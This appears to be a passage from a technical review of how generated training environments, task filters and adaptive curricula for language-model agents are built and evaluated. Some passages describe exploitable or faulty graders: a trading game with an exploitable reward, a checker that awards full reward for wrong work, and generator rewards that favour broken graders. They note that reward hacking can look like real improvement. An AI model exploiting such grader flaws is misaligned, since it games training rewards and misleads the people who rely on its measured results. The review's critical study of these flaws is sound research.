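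The two-model test is poorly suited to finding rewards that are close to random, which is the purpose Zhang and colleagues give for it. With random rewards, each model would be ahead about half the time, so at least half of such environments should pass. An environment also passes if both models always score zero. In MemoryMatching, an environment in AutoEnv-36, Qwen-2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored 0, and no learning method helped. The environment could be very hard or broken, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

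Environments with exploitable rewards can also pass the test, since a stronger model is often better at finding the exploit. InterDimension, the trading game that rewards trading back and forth, passed all three stages. The test may also remove sound environments in which the weaker model happens to do better.

This stage also affects the benchmark results. GPT-4o-mini averages 12% on AutoEnv-36 and DeepSeek-V3.1 34%, partly because the pipeline had already removed the worlds in which GPT-4o-mini consistently did better.

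### Human review and the cost of a usable environment

The reviewed themes, rewritten like the one for Dream Sequence Navigation, had an overall yield of 80%, and the others 60%. Most of the difference arose in the two-model test, where 87.0% of the reviewed environments passed, compared with 70.3% of the unreviewed ones. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that vague themes lead to inconsistent rules.

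How much the review helped depends on how the 25 themes were chosen. If they were promising to begin with, the yield would have been higher anyway, and if they were the vaguest ones, the review helped more than the figures suggest. The groups are also small enough that a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if the review had no effect. Running the same themes with and without review would be a better test.

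The average cost of $4.12 covers all 100 attempted themes, including the failures. The cost per usable environment is therefore higher:

$4.12 × 100 / 65 = $6.34 per environment that passed

$4.12 × 100 / 36 = $11.44 per environment in AutoEnv-36

The first figure is more relevant to training. Zhang and colleagues chose the final 36 worlds for variety and left out worlds that were too easy or too hard for a benchmark, but some of those might still be good for training.

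Excluding human labour, each environment that passed cost $7.22 without review and $4.35 with it, a saving of about $2.30 for each theme reviewed. A reviewer paid $30 an hour would have to finish each theme in under five minutes for the review to save money. The better reason to review themes is that it may improve the environments.

### Agent-World's two-in-five rule

*Agent-World* keeps a task only if an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the task survives with probability

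1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no success and of exactly one.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that the task survives |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 99% |

Even if the grader wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, the rule removes 98% of impossible tasks. But it also removes 92% of the tasks that the agent solves one time in ten. These can be good training tasks, since a GRPO group of 64 rollouts would almost always contain a success.

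Making more attempts helps only if the grader is strict. Keeping every task with at least one success in 20 attempts would retain 88% of the tasks with a 10% success rate, but also 64% of the impossible tasks whose grader wrongly accepts 5% of failures.

The rule also doesn't show whether the stored answer is right. If the program for the rainy-day question leaves out "light rain", and the agent makes the same mistake in 40% of its attempts, the task passes the filter 66% of the time. For the tasks built from tool graphs, *Agent-World* words the rule differently, requiring a "consistent answer" in at least two runs. If this only means that two runs agree with each other, it is an even weaker check of correctness.

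Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro succeeded one time in ten on most of the finished tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. If the filtering agent had done no better, the pipeline would have needed about 61,000 candidates to produce 5,000 tasks. Perhaps the filtering agent was better at these tasks, or some of its successes were agreements on a wrong answer. The pipeline may also have made the tasks harder after filtering, in which case the rule never applied to the final versions.

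*ProgAgent* filters tasks by a range of success rates instead of a minimum. It makes eight attempts at each of four sizes of every task and keeps the task only if the success rate is above 0 and below 0.8 at every size. This removed 35 of 250 tasks. The filter is strict for hard tasks, because one with a 10% chance of success per attempt at every size would pass only about 11% of the time.

### Faulty tasks that survive a pass-rate filter

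The most detailed evidence on the faulty tasks that such filters miss comes from SWE-Gym, the 2024 collection of real bug reports. People wrote its tests, so the error rates may not apply to generated tasks, but the filtering problem is the same. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to examine each requirement in the tests. When either model suspected that a requirement was unfair, both wrote alternative repairs that followed the bug report and ran the tests on them. A task counted as faulty if its tests rejected a repair that at least one model considered reasonable.

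By this measure, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged were faulty. They then sampled 512 tasks for training and measured how often Qwen3.5-9B solved each one in eight attempts. Excluding tasks that a clearer bug report could fix, 74% of the tasks the model never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks therefore seems like a good way to remove faulty tasks.

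However, those tasks hardly affect training, because a GRPO group without a success has no learning signal. The faulty tasks that were never solved accounted for 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved accounted for 19.5% before the filter and 19.9% after it.

One of these tasks is to add a warning about an outdated feature. The instructions don't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the original developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four others failed only because they phrased it differently, so the update taught the model to guess the developers' wording.

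Yikai Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks. The audited set had the same mix of difficulty as the original one. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
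| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Averaged over both benchmarks, the audited tasks improved the model by 3.9 points, the original ones by 1.4 and the filtered ones by 0.9. One filtered run did unusually badly. Without it, the filtered tasks' gain would be 2.3 points, slightly more than the original tasks' but still less than the audited tasks'. Part of the audited tasks' advantage may come from the hard tasks among them, which the model could solve and therefore learn from.

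The audit also makes mistakes. Two authors checked 45 of the requirements it flagged, without seeing its verdicts, and both agreed with the audit on 33. They agreed with it on all eight requirements from tasks that the model never solved, but on only 25 of the 37 from tasks that the model sometimes solved. The 20% figure is therefore probably too high. It falls to 13% if it includes only the faults that both models confirmed.

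Repairing a task can be better than dropping it. One task had a success rate of zero, so a pass-rate filter would have dropped it, but adding one sentence to its bug report raised the rate to seven in eight. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting some of the GPT agents' work, which is little compared with the $480 that Mechanize estimates for training on a task once.

### Audits of generated tasks

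*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generated 17,000 web research tasks with detailed rubrics and Python graders. Its filters removed tasks with inconsistent rubrics or broken graders and kept 5,934, or 35%. Four graduate students checked 50 of the grading scripts. Two didn't run properly and six applied the rubric incorrectly, so up to 16% were faulty.

Ten annotators later inspected 100 tasks from the final fine-tuning data, spending more than an hour on some of them. Only four had faults, such as a grader with a requirement that wasn't in the rubric. The rate was lower partly because an additional filter had kept only tasks on which a teacher model got a perfect score, if necessary on a second try after seeing the grader's feedback. So the 4% applies to tasks that a strong model has already solved, while reinforcement learning may also use tasks that no model has solved yet.

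| Collection | Origin of the tasks | How people or models looked for faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QUEST* | Generated | Annotators inspected 100 tasks that a teacher had solved | 4% faulty |
| Scale-SWE | Real repairs, partly generated text and tests | PhD students judged 100 tasks | 6% faulty |
| SWE-Gym | Real repairs | Two models tried to find reasonable repairs that the tests reject | 55% faulty |

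These rates don't show that generated tasks are better than human-built ones. Searching for a correct solution that the tests reject is a much more demanding check than reading a task to judge whether it seems valid. The same search might find many more faults in *QUEST* and Scale-SWE.

Different methods also find different faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a human-built benchmark, audited the 731 tasks in two ways. In the first audit, a model compared the instructions with the tests and reference solutions, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. The second audit, which ran coding agents on the tasks and examined their failures, flagged 54, of which only 15 were among the 161. The revision eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks, so the two audits together had flagged at most 42% of them.

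### Variety

A filter that examines tasks one at a time can't detect when many valid tasks are nearly identical. ClawEnvKit tries to prevent such repetition by varying the action each new task requires and removing duplicates.

*NexForge* (2026), a generator of terminal tasks, offers some evidence that variety can matter more than the quality of individual tasks. One version of the generator lacked the scenarios on which it normally bases its tasks, and another lacked the profile that sets the mix of task types. The version without scenarios produced the tasks that scored lowest for quality, mainly because they came with fewer files to work on, but it led to better results on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the version without the profile. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a pipeline should check the whole collection as well as each task.

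Filtering can reduce variety. Suppose half of the candidate tasks have a 50% success rate and the other half 10%. The easier tasks would make up 91% of those that pass Agent-World's two-in-five rule.

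## Adapting tasks to the learner during training

Filtering before training selects tasks that suit the model's initial ability, but the right difficulty changes as the model improves. Several systems therefore write or alter tasks during training, based on the model's latest results.

### Why half is the usual target

Suppose a learner passes a task with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is p, so a pass lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it. The variance of the reward is

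p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The variance peaks at 0.25 when the learner's success rate p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and to 0 when the learner always fails or always passes.

In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) connect this to learning through REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm. Each update multiplies the gap between the reward and its average by a vector that points toward making the attempt more likely. If this vector is typically about as long for passes as for failures, the expected squared size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing. They conclude that tasks of intermediate difficulty give the strongest training signal.

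However, they train with GRPO, for which the exact success rate matters less. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in any group with mixed results the average squared advantage is 1, whatever the success rate p is. Only the chance of getting a mixed group still depends on p, and for eight rollouts it is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Variance, as a share of its maximum | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
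|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99% |
| 30% or 70% | 84% | 94% |
| 20% or 80% | 64% | 83% |
| 10% or 90% | 36% | 57% |
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 15% |

A generator for GRPO therefore gains little by hitting 50% exactly, since most groups give a signal anywhere between 20 and 80%.

A strong signal can also be useless. Suppose the shop's customer has two late orders, the task is still "refund the late order", and the grader accepts only one of them. A learner that picks between the two at random passes half the time, so the task has the highest possible variance, but the learner can only guess which order the grader accepts.

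### From obstacle courses to generated code

Researchers were adapting environments to learners before language models could write environments. POET, which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, maintains a collection of obstacle courses and trains a simulated walking robot on each. It makes new courses by randomly changing old ones, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and tests robots on one another's courses.

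PAIRED, introduced by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues in 2020, trains a builder of environments together with two learners, the protagonist and the antagonist. The builder's reward for an environment θ is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

Here U_θ is the total reward that a learner gets in θ. The regret is 0 if the environment is impossible, because both learners get nothing, and also if it is trivial, because both succeed. It is high only when the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist doesn't, which also proves that the environment is solvable. The task with two late orders would have an average regret of 0, because both learners would pass half the time. The drawback is having to train a second learner.

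Another measure is learning progress, the change in a learner's success rate. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) cites its use in a 2021 study of Minecraft. This measure would also give the task with two late orders a low value, since practice doesn't raise the success rate.

POET and PAIRED assemble their environments from a fixed set of parts, such as gaps and walls. Language models can write new environments as code, as in two 2024 examples given by Yeo and colleagues. In OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor and colleagues, language models write both the environment and the reward function, and the system looks for tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. Requiring tasks to be interesting addresses a weakness of difficulty measures, which can't distinguish a new kind of task from a small variation on an old one. In Eurekaverse,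 by Liang and colleagues, a language model designs increasingly difficult terrain for a four-legged robot as the robot improves.

Yeo and colleagues' system rearranges furniture for a simulated home robot. In one call, a language model examines a map of the robot's path and lists concerns, such as passing too close to an object. In another, it moves or rotates one object at a time, and a script stops the object before it hits anything. Yeo and colleagues show a rearranged room with narrower pathways but leave training a robot on such rooms to future work. The example shows that a model can edit a scene in response to a robot's behaviour, but not that the robot learns more from the edited scene.

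The selection rule may also work against the goal of improving the robot in homes it hasn't seen. The generator looks for the solvable layout in which the current robot scores worst. If the robot almost never succeeds there, reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from.

### Agent-World's diagnosis loop

*Agent-World* adapts its tasks in rounds, each with five steps:

1. The pipeline samples five environments from each of its 20 top-level categories, or 100 in total, and writes new tasks and graders for them.
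2. The current model attempts the tasks.
3. A diagnosis agent, based on GPT-OSS-120B, reads the failed attempts, error statistics and descriptions of the tools and data. It ranks the weakest environments and writes guidelines for new tasks in each.
4. The pipeline follows these guidelines to write targeted tasks, and enlarges the databases where necessary.
5. The model continues GRPO training on the new tasks.

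In the shop, the failed attempts might show that the model refunds the most expensive order without looking up any shipments. The guidelines could then specify tasks in which the late order is the cheapest.

The team ran two rounds with its own 14B model and with EnvScaler-8B, which Song and colleagues had trained in other generated environments.

| Model and benchmark | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
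|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B, MCP-Mark PostgreSQL | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| Agent-World-14B, BFCL V4 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| EnvScaler-8B, MCP-Mark PostgreSQL | 9.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 |
| EnvScaler-8B, BFCL V4 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.0 |

On τ²-Bench, EnvScaler-8B gained 3.7 points and the 14B model 5.2, whichever of its conflicting scores is right.

*Agent-World*'s main results use the 14B model's final scores, so they already include the loop's effect. Plain Qwen3-14B scored 41.0 on BFCL V4, so about 11 of the 15 points gained came before the loop began. The PostgreSQL gains are larger but are based on few tasks. If the test has 21 tasks, as its scores suggest, a gain of 8.6 points is less than two tasks and 5.6 points is about one.

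These experiments compare the model after each round only with the model before it. No model received the same extra training on new tasks written without the diagnosis, so the gains could come from additional reinforcement learning, additional tasks or the targeting. The results for EnvScaler-8B don't show which, because that model had never trained in Agent-World's environments, and ordinary tasks from them might have helped it just as much. A fairer test would train two copies of a model for the same number of steps on equally many new tasks, but use the guidelines to generate tasks for only one copy.

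### Rewarding the generator for difficulty

GenEnv includes a comparison closer to this. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B writes tasks and another attempts them. If the learner solves a share p̂ of a batch, the generator's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

R equals 1 when the learner solves exactly half the batch, and β determines how quickly R falls as the success rate moves away from half. The system drops any batch with a success rate below 40% or above 60%, then fine-tunes the generator on its remaining tasks, giving more weight to those with a higher R. If β is 10, for example, R varies only between 0.90 and 1 among the remaining batches, so the generator learns to imitate all of their tasks almost equally.

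A success rate measured from a few attempts is noisy. Guo and colleagues prove that with enough attempts the reward ranks task types correctly. If the true success rates of two types differ by d in their distance from 0.5, and each type gets at least n attempts, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most

4 · exp(−(2/9) · d² · n)

For d = 0.2, reducing this bound to 5% requires about 493 attempts per type. The actual error is probably much smaller than the bound, but the theorem provides no guarantee for small batches.

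The learner's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% to the target range and mostly stayed there, which suggests that the tasks became harder as the learner improved. The learner's answers also grew from 137 to 204 tokens by the sixth epoch. Guo and colleagues interpret this growth as a sign of harder tasks, but length is a weak measure of difficulty.

The trained 7B model averaged 53.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the original model. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, where the score rose from 14.2 to 54.5. These figures combine the effects of more training, new tasks and targeting. To isolate targeting, Guo and colleagues also used a generator that wrote new tasks every epoch but was never trained on the difficulty reward. On validation tasks from BFCL, the full system scored 0.458, which they describe as 12.3% better than this untargeted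 version. The Agent-World experiments lack this kind of control, but the comparison covers only one benchmark, and Guo and colleagues don't report the number of runs or how much the results varied between them.

GenEnv also claims to need 3.3 times less data than training on tasks written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used 1,777 examples and scored 0.438. The comparison counts GenEnv's 544 original examples but apparently not the tasks its generator writes during training. The untargeted version wrote four variations per prompt in every epoch, so ten epochs with all 544 prompts would produce 21,760 tasks. If the full system did the same, it used about 12 times as many generated tasks as the Gemini baseline, though it may still be cheaper because its generator is a small model.

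### Altering an existing environment

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, keep an existing environment and its human-written grader, and place a layer of code between the environment and the learner. The layer can contain three kinds of plug-in. For the ALFWorld task "put a clean mug on the desk", they could work as follows:

- A Stage carries out some actions before the learner starts, e.g. hides the mug in a closed drawer.
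- A Contract changes what the learner can do or see, e.g. cuts the description of the room to two sentences.
- A Chain adds another task, such as heating a potato, and the learner passes only if it completes both.

An agent called EnvRigger writes the Stages and Contracts. It examines five attempts at a task, diagnoses the learner's weaknesses, writes a change and tests it on five new attempts. It then accepts the change, rejects it or revises it, up to five times. In the main experiments, EnvRigger uses the same model as the learner, so the gains don't come from a stronger teacher.

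Huang and colleagues tested whether EnvRigger can control difficulty on 100 ALFWorld tasks, most of which the learner either always or never solved. EnvRigger's changes raised the share of tasks with a success rate between 40 and 60% over ten attempts from 6% to 80%. The true share is probably lower. Even if every task had a success probability of exactly 50%, ten fresh attempts would include four to six successes only 66% of the time. The 80% may therefore come from the same attempts that EnvRigger used to choose the changes. The changes did make the tasks harder overall, lowering the average success rate from 74% to 48%.

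For reinforcement learning, the team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 150 steps, either on the original environments or on the altered ones.

| Test | Original environments | Altered environments |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar kinds of task | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| WebShop, success rate | 66.0 | 67.4 |

The training used a single random seed, so the two smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The number of steps was equal, but the altered environments took more total computation because, unlike the originals, they had to be prepared. Huang and colleagues estimate that this preparation takes 228 million tokens for ALFWorld, almost all of them for attempts at the tasks.

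The remaining experiments leave the learner's weights unchanged and update its instructions with written lessons from its attempts. With 300 environments, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.7% to 54.8%. The same number of unaltered environments gave 52.1%, and generated ones from SWE-smith gave 50.4%. This comparison does include untargeted environments, but the lead over the unaltered ones is only 2.7 points, which is about the standard deviation between runs in the team's main results on the same benchmark.

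### A model that designs its own mazes

*From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the designer to choosing numbers, whereas the designer in *EnvHarness* writes code. The learner, Qwen3-4B, has to plan collision-free paths for two agents across a grid with holes. For each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10, a maze generator has three settings: that size's share of the 4,000 training mazes, the density of holes, and the share of mazes in which one agent has to wait for the other. After a training round, the model reads a breakdown of its failures and chooses the settings for the next round. Fixed rules check the paths, so the designer cannot introduce errors into the grader.

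Training has three rounds. The paper inconsistently gives the number of passes through the mazes per round as two and three, so at eight rollouts per maze, a full run takes either 192,000 or 288,000 rollouts. The test mazes contain three to five agents, more than the training mazes did. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions.

| Model | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
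| Qwen3-4B, no training | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Trained with one random choice of settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Trained with settings from the original Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| Trained with settings from the current learner | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, no maze training | 46.2 | 27.0 | 13.5 |

Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a small model trained on mazes can beat larger models that weren't, and that the adaptive settings did better than a single random choice of settings, which may have been a poor one. It doesn't support their claims that their 4B model outperforms carefully designed curricula and, as an environment designer, much larger proprietary models. The results include no hand-designed curriculum, and GPT-5.4, Grok-4.2, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Kimi K2.5 only solved mazes and never designed a training set.

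Even this advantage may be unreliable. When Chen and colleagues added details of the training algorithm and its reward to the designer's prompt, the three-agent score fell from 51.7 to 38.8, below the random baseline. The drop is larger than the gain from adaptive settings. Either small changes to the prompt greatly affect the score or results vary widely between runs, and the team reports no repeated runs that would show which. They also chose the final prompt from six versions based on scores on the test mazes, which favours a prompt that scored well by chance.

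### Narrowing, forgetting and flawed graders

A designer that follows the learner's results can stop covering part of the task range. When the original Qwen3-4B chose the settings, it first dropped all mazes of 7×7 and larger, which may partly explain why its choices led to worse results than the current learner's. But giving a task type less weight isn't always harmful. The current learner cut the share of 10×10 mazes to 5% and then 3%, yet with three agents it solved 32.0% of them, compared with 19.3% for the random baseline. Practice on slightly smaller mazes apparently helped it solve the larger ones.

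Adaptation can also run out of useful tasks. By the third round of the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the learner in *EnvHarness* succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the training tasks. EnvRigger tried to make these tasks harder, but its changes either had no effect or made success impossible, so the tasks contributed nothing further to training.

A learner may lose old skills when new tasks replace old ones. With one of the maze prompts, the designer changed nearly all the settings at once and added holes to the small mazes, which the learner could already solve. Its success on small mazes then fell. Designs that left most maze sizes unchanged avoided this. GenEnv keeps earlier attempts in its training pool to preserve old skills, although Guo and colleagues don't report a run without the pool. In the algorithm for Agent-World's loop, each new round trains only on the targeted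 tasks. Scores rose on all three benchmarks, but those scores don't show whether the model got worse in the environments where it had been strong.

Aiming for a particular success rate can favour flawed graders, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose a learner solves every refund task, and the generator starts storing the wrong order number in half of them. The measured success rate falls to 50%, and GenEnv's reward for the generator reaches its maximum. Agent-World's diagnosis could be wrong in a similar way despite the two-in-five filter, because a grader that rejects many correct attempts makes the learner look weak in that environment.

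None of these studies measures whether grader errors become more common as the generator adapts. Huang and colleagues argue that success signals drift when a language model simulates the environment, but they don't test this. The closest evidence is the audit of SWE-Gym described above, which shows that selecting tasks by difficulty can leave faulty ones in place. It doesn't show that a generator learns to write more of them. Using a trusted grader to check equally large samples of tasks from early and late in training would show whether errors become more common.

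Keeping a human-written grader avoids this problem, but a learner can still learn something false from the altered environment. To discourage a learner from editing files with the standard command `sed`, EnvRigger wrote a Contract that silently damaged the indentation of two files whenever the learner used the command. The learner wrote down the lesson that it should edit files with Python scripts instead. That is often sensible advice, but the learner based it on damage that the Contract had caused, not `sed`.

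## What the papers measure and what they leave out

A team may call its generated environments effective because the programs run, because strong models score higher in them than weak ones, or because a trained model got better at something. These claims need different evidence, which falls into four levels:

1. **The output runs.** The shop's database loads, the tools return results and the grader returns a score. This shows that training could start. A grader that gives every attempt the same reward would also pass.
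2. **Models score differently on it.** If a strong model refunds the late order more often than a weak one, the shop may work as a test. The difference can still come from something other than the intended skill.
3. **A learner trained on it improves on tasks like it.** This shows that a policy can learn from the reward. If the same generated grader scores the test, real improvement and reward hacking look alike.
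4. **The learner improves on independent benchmarks.** It has then learned something that works with other people's tools and graders. This doesn't show which part of the training helped, or whether human-built environments would have helped more.

Not every system needs the fourth level. Eureka is meant to make a robot perform one particular task, so it makes sense to test the robot on that task with a human-written measure of success.

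ClawEnvKit shows how hard the second level is to interpret. Li and colleagues tested eight models on its 1,040 tasks, and the average scores ranged from 43.6 to 58.8. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano scored 54.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.4, although Opus completed slightly more of the work. GPT-5-nano scored higher because it broke fewer safety rules, and breaking one sets the score for a task to zero. The agent software affected scores about as much as the model did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout, scores ranged from 53.2 to 69.0 depending on the software.

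An example from EnvScaler shows errors that the first two levels can miss. The agent has to send a corrected invitation, link it to an existing conversation, archive that conversation and delete the old message, among other steps. Nine generated functions check the result. One returns true from the start, because another user already has the contact's number. One can never return true, because it looks for an "archived" mark on the conversation, but the archiving tool writes to a separate list. A third should check that the conversation links to the new message, but it only checks that the conversation no longer links to the old one, so deleting the old message satisfies it.

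In Song and colleagues' published transcript for this task, the agent links the invitation to a conversation it just created instead of the existing one. Under the published code, the agent still earns 8/9, the highest possible reward. This is only one task, but its environment had passed EnvScaler's quality checks, which test the tools, not the scoring functions.

### Eight systems compared

The comparison below includes one system not covered so far, *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses one agent to find tool documentation online, one to write a database and tools, and one to test them. This produced 85 environments with 842 tools. When EnvFactory picks a sequence of tools for a task, it works backwards to add any tool whose output a later one needs. It then makes the request vaguer, like one a real user might write.

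| System | Part generated | Learner trained by reinforcement learning | Independent benchmark | Human-built baseline | Generation cost | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward function | Yes | No, tested on the training task | Yes, the benchmarks' own rewards | Under a day on eight A100 GPUs per search, including training | 5 per final reward |
| Text2Reward | Reward function | Yes | No, tested on the training task | Yes, expert rewards | None found | 5 |
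| AutoEnv | World, rewards, levels | No | No | No | $4.12 per attempted environment | Not applicable |
| Agent-World | Databases, tools, tasks, graders | Yes, after fine-tuning | Yes, 23 | None found | None found | None found |
| EnvScaler, by Song and colleagues | Databases, tools, tasks, graders | Yes, with and without fine-tuning | Yes, 3 | One comparison, fine-tuning only | $1.02 per environment, $0.06 per task | None found |
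| EnvFactory, by Xu and colleagues | Databases, tools, tasks, reference solutions | Yes, with and without fine-tuning | Yes, 4 | No | 223,000 tokens per environment | None found |
| ClawEnvKit, by Li and colleagues | Tasks, data, scoring rules | No | No | Yes, for task quality only | $80 for 1,040 environments | Not applicable |
| Environment translation, by Karten and colleagues | Fast versions of simulators | Yes | No, tested in the original program | Yes, the original simulators | Under $10 per environment | 10 |

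"None found" leaves open that an appendix gives the figure.

The costs are hard to compare because they cover different work. Building EnvFactory's 85 environments took about 19 million tokens and, at the rates Xu and colleagues give, writing and solving the tasks took about 710 million more. A price per environment therefore leaves out most of the cost of a training set. Eureka's figure, by contrast, includes training.

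Comparisons with human-built baselines also measure different things. In ClawEnvKit, a model judge rated generated tasks higher than human-written ones for coherence (0.59 against 0.51) and clarity (3.54 against 3.38 out of 5). Li and colleagues attribute the coherence gap to format, because the judge could read the scoring rules of the generated tasks, but those of the human-written tasks were in code it couldn't inspect. The ratings are weak evidence of which tasks a model would learn more from.

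### Testing a model three times is not training it three times

Song and colleagues ran each EnvScaler model three times on every benchmark and averaged the scores. This reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers. It doesn't reduce the effect of chance in training, where another random seed produces a different model. If a team trains m models and tests each one k times, the variance of the average score is

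σ_train² / m + σ_test² / (m · k)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs and 1.5 points between tests of the same model. The average of three tests of one model then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and running a hundred tests only lowers this to 2.0. The average of three separately trained models, each tested once, has a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

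A single training run can't show how much results vary between runs, and that variation differs a lot between environments. In the translation work, ten policies trained for the simulated robot HalfCheetah averaged 1,398 with a standard deviation of 497. For Pong, the average was 28.0 and the standard deviation 0.3.

The ten seeds also show a difference that the policy transfer test missed. Karten and colleagues define the gap they want to rule out as the difference in quality between policies trained in the two versions, but the test only compares how each policy performs in both. For PokeJAX, policies trained in the translation had a win rate 9.3 points higher than policies trained in the original, whichever version they played in, with standard deviations below one point. This is a gap by the team's definition, although the rules may well be identical and the faster version may simply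 have allowed more training.

Small benchmarks add uncertainty. EnvScaler's 8B model gained 12.5 points on the agent part of ACEBench, a test of tool use. This part has only 50 tasks, so the gain is about five tasks.

### Borrowed baselines

Xu and colleagues compare their EnvFactory models with those already released by the EnvScaler and Agent World Model (AWM) teams. EnvScaler's models were trained on 11,572 tasks in 191 environments, AWM's on 3,315 tasks in 526 environments, and EnvFactory's on 2,575 tasks in 85. The three teams also used different models to write the environments, and different training recipes. Xu and colleagues conclude that EnvFactory is more efficient. Among the 8B models, EnvFactory's leads EnvScaler's by 0.7 points on the paper's overall average but is behind on multi-turn tool calls and on τ²-Bench. The comparison shows that a small set can do about as well as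 a larger one, but not whether this is due to better environments, better tasks or a better recipe.

Released models let other teams check a result. Xu and colleagues tested EnvScaler's three models on the multi-turn part of BFCL v3, which Song and colleagues had also used. Qwen3-8B without EnvScaler training scored 28.9 in one paper and 41.3 in the other, so scores from different papers are not comparable. The gains from training were much closer. The 1.7B, 4B and 8B models gained 13.3, 12.6 and 13.0 points in Song and colleagues' tests, and 13.4, 11.5 and 10.6 points in Xu and colleagues'.

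On τ²-Bench, even the gains disagree. The Agent-World team and Xu and colleagues apparently tested the same released 8B models:

| Tested by | Plain Qwen3-8B | EnvScaler-8B | AWM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent-World team | 26.2 | 37.9 (+11.7) | 34.4 (+8.2) |
| Xu and colleagues | 32.3 | 34.3 (+2.0) | 28.4 (−3.9) |

AWM's environments seem to help in one test and hurt in the other. Scores on τ²-Bench could depend on which language model plays the customer and on the settings for the model being trained. Whatever caused the difference, a gain of a few points on this benchmark is weak evidence that the environments help.

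### What reinforcement learning adds

Agent-World's main results combine imitation of a stronger model with reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report the stages separately, and also tried reinforcement learning alone. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Training environments and benchmark | No training | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
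| EnvScaler, BFCL v3 multi-turn | 28.9 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| EnvScaler, Tau-Bench | 38.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| EnvScaler, ACEBench | 60.0 | 71.7 | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| EnvFactory, BFCL v3 multi-turn | 41.3 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 49.0 |
| EnvFactory, τ²-Bench | 32.3 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 33.7 |
| EnvFactory, VitaBench | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 18.7 |

(Song and colleagues' table for reinforcement learning alone seems to have the ACEBench and Tau-Bench headings swapped, judging by the untrained scores. The figures here correct for this.)

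Reinforcement learning alone raised five of the six scores. EnvFactory's learners still had some help from a stronger model, because their reward depends on both the final database state and how closely their tool calls match DeepSeek-V3.2's reference solution. EnvScaler's reward checks only the final state, and all three of its scores rose. These gains are the most direct evidence in these papers that small models can learn transferable skills from generated rewards.

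One of the six results is not fully independent, because the setting behind it seems to have been chosen on the test itself. Xu and colleagues used BFCL to compare five ways of weighting the two parts of EnvFactory's reward. The best setting peaked at 41.38% with the 4B model, which is also that model's reported BFCL score for reinforcement learning alone. The 8B model may have used the same setting. They did not use VitaBench, which tests agents on everyday services such as deliveries and travel, to choose the setting.

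### Overlap between training sources and tests

A generator that draws on public material may reproduce parts of a public benchmark. If the training environment shares the benchmark's tools, data or tasks, part of the score measures familiarity with them. It is harmless for the two to share only a subject, since a model meant for customer service should practise customer service.

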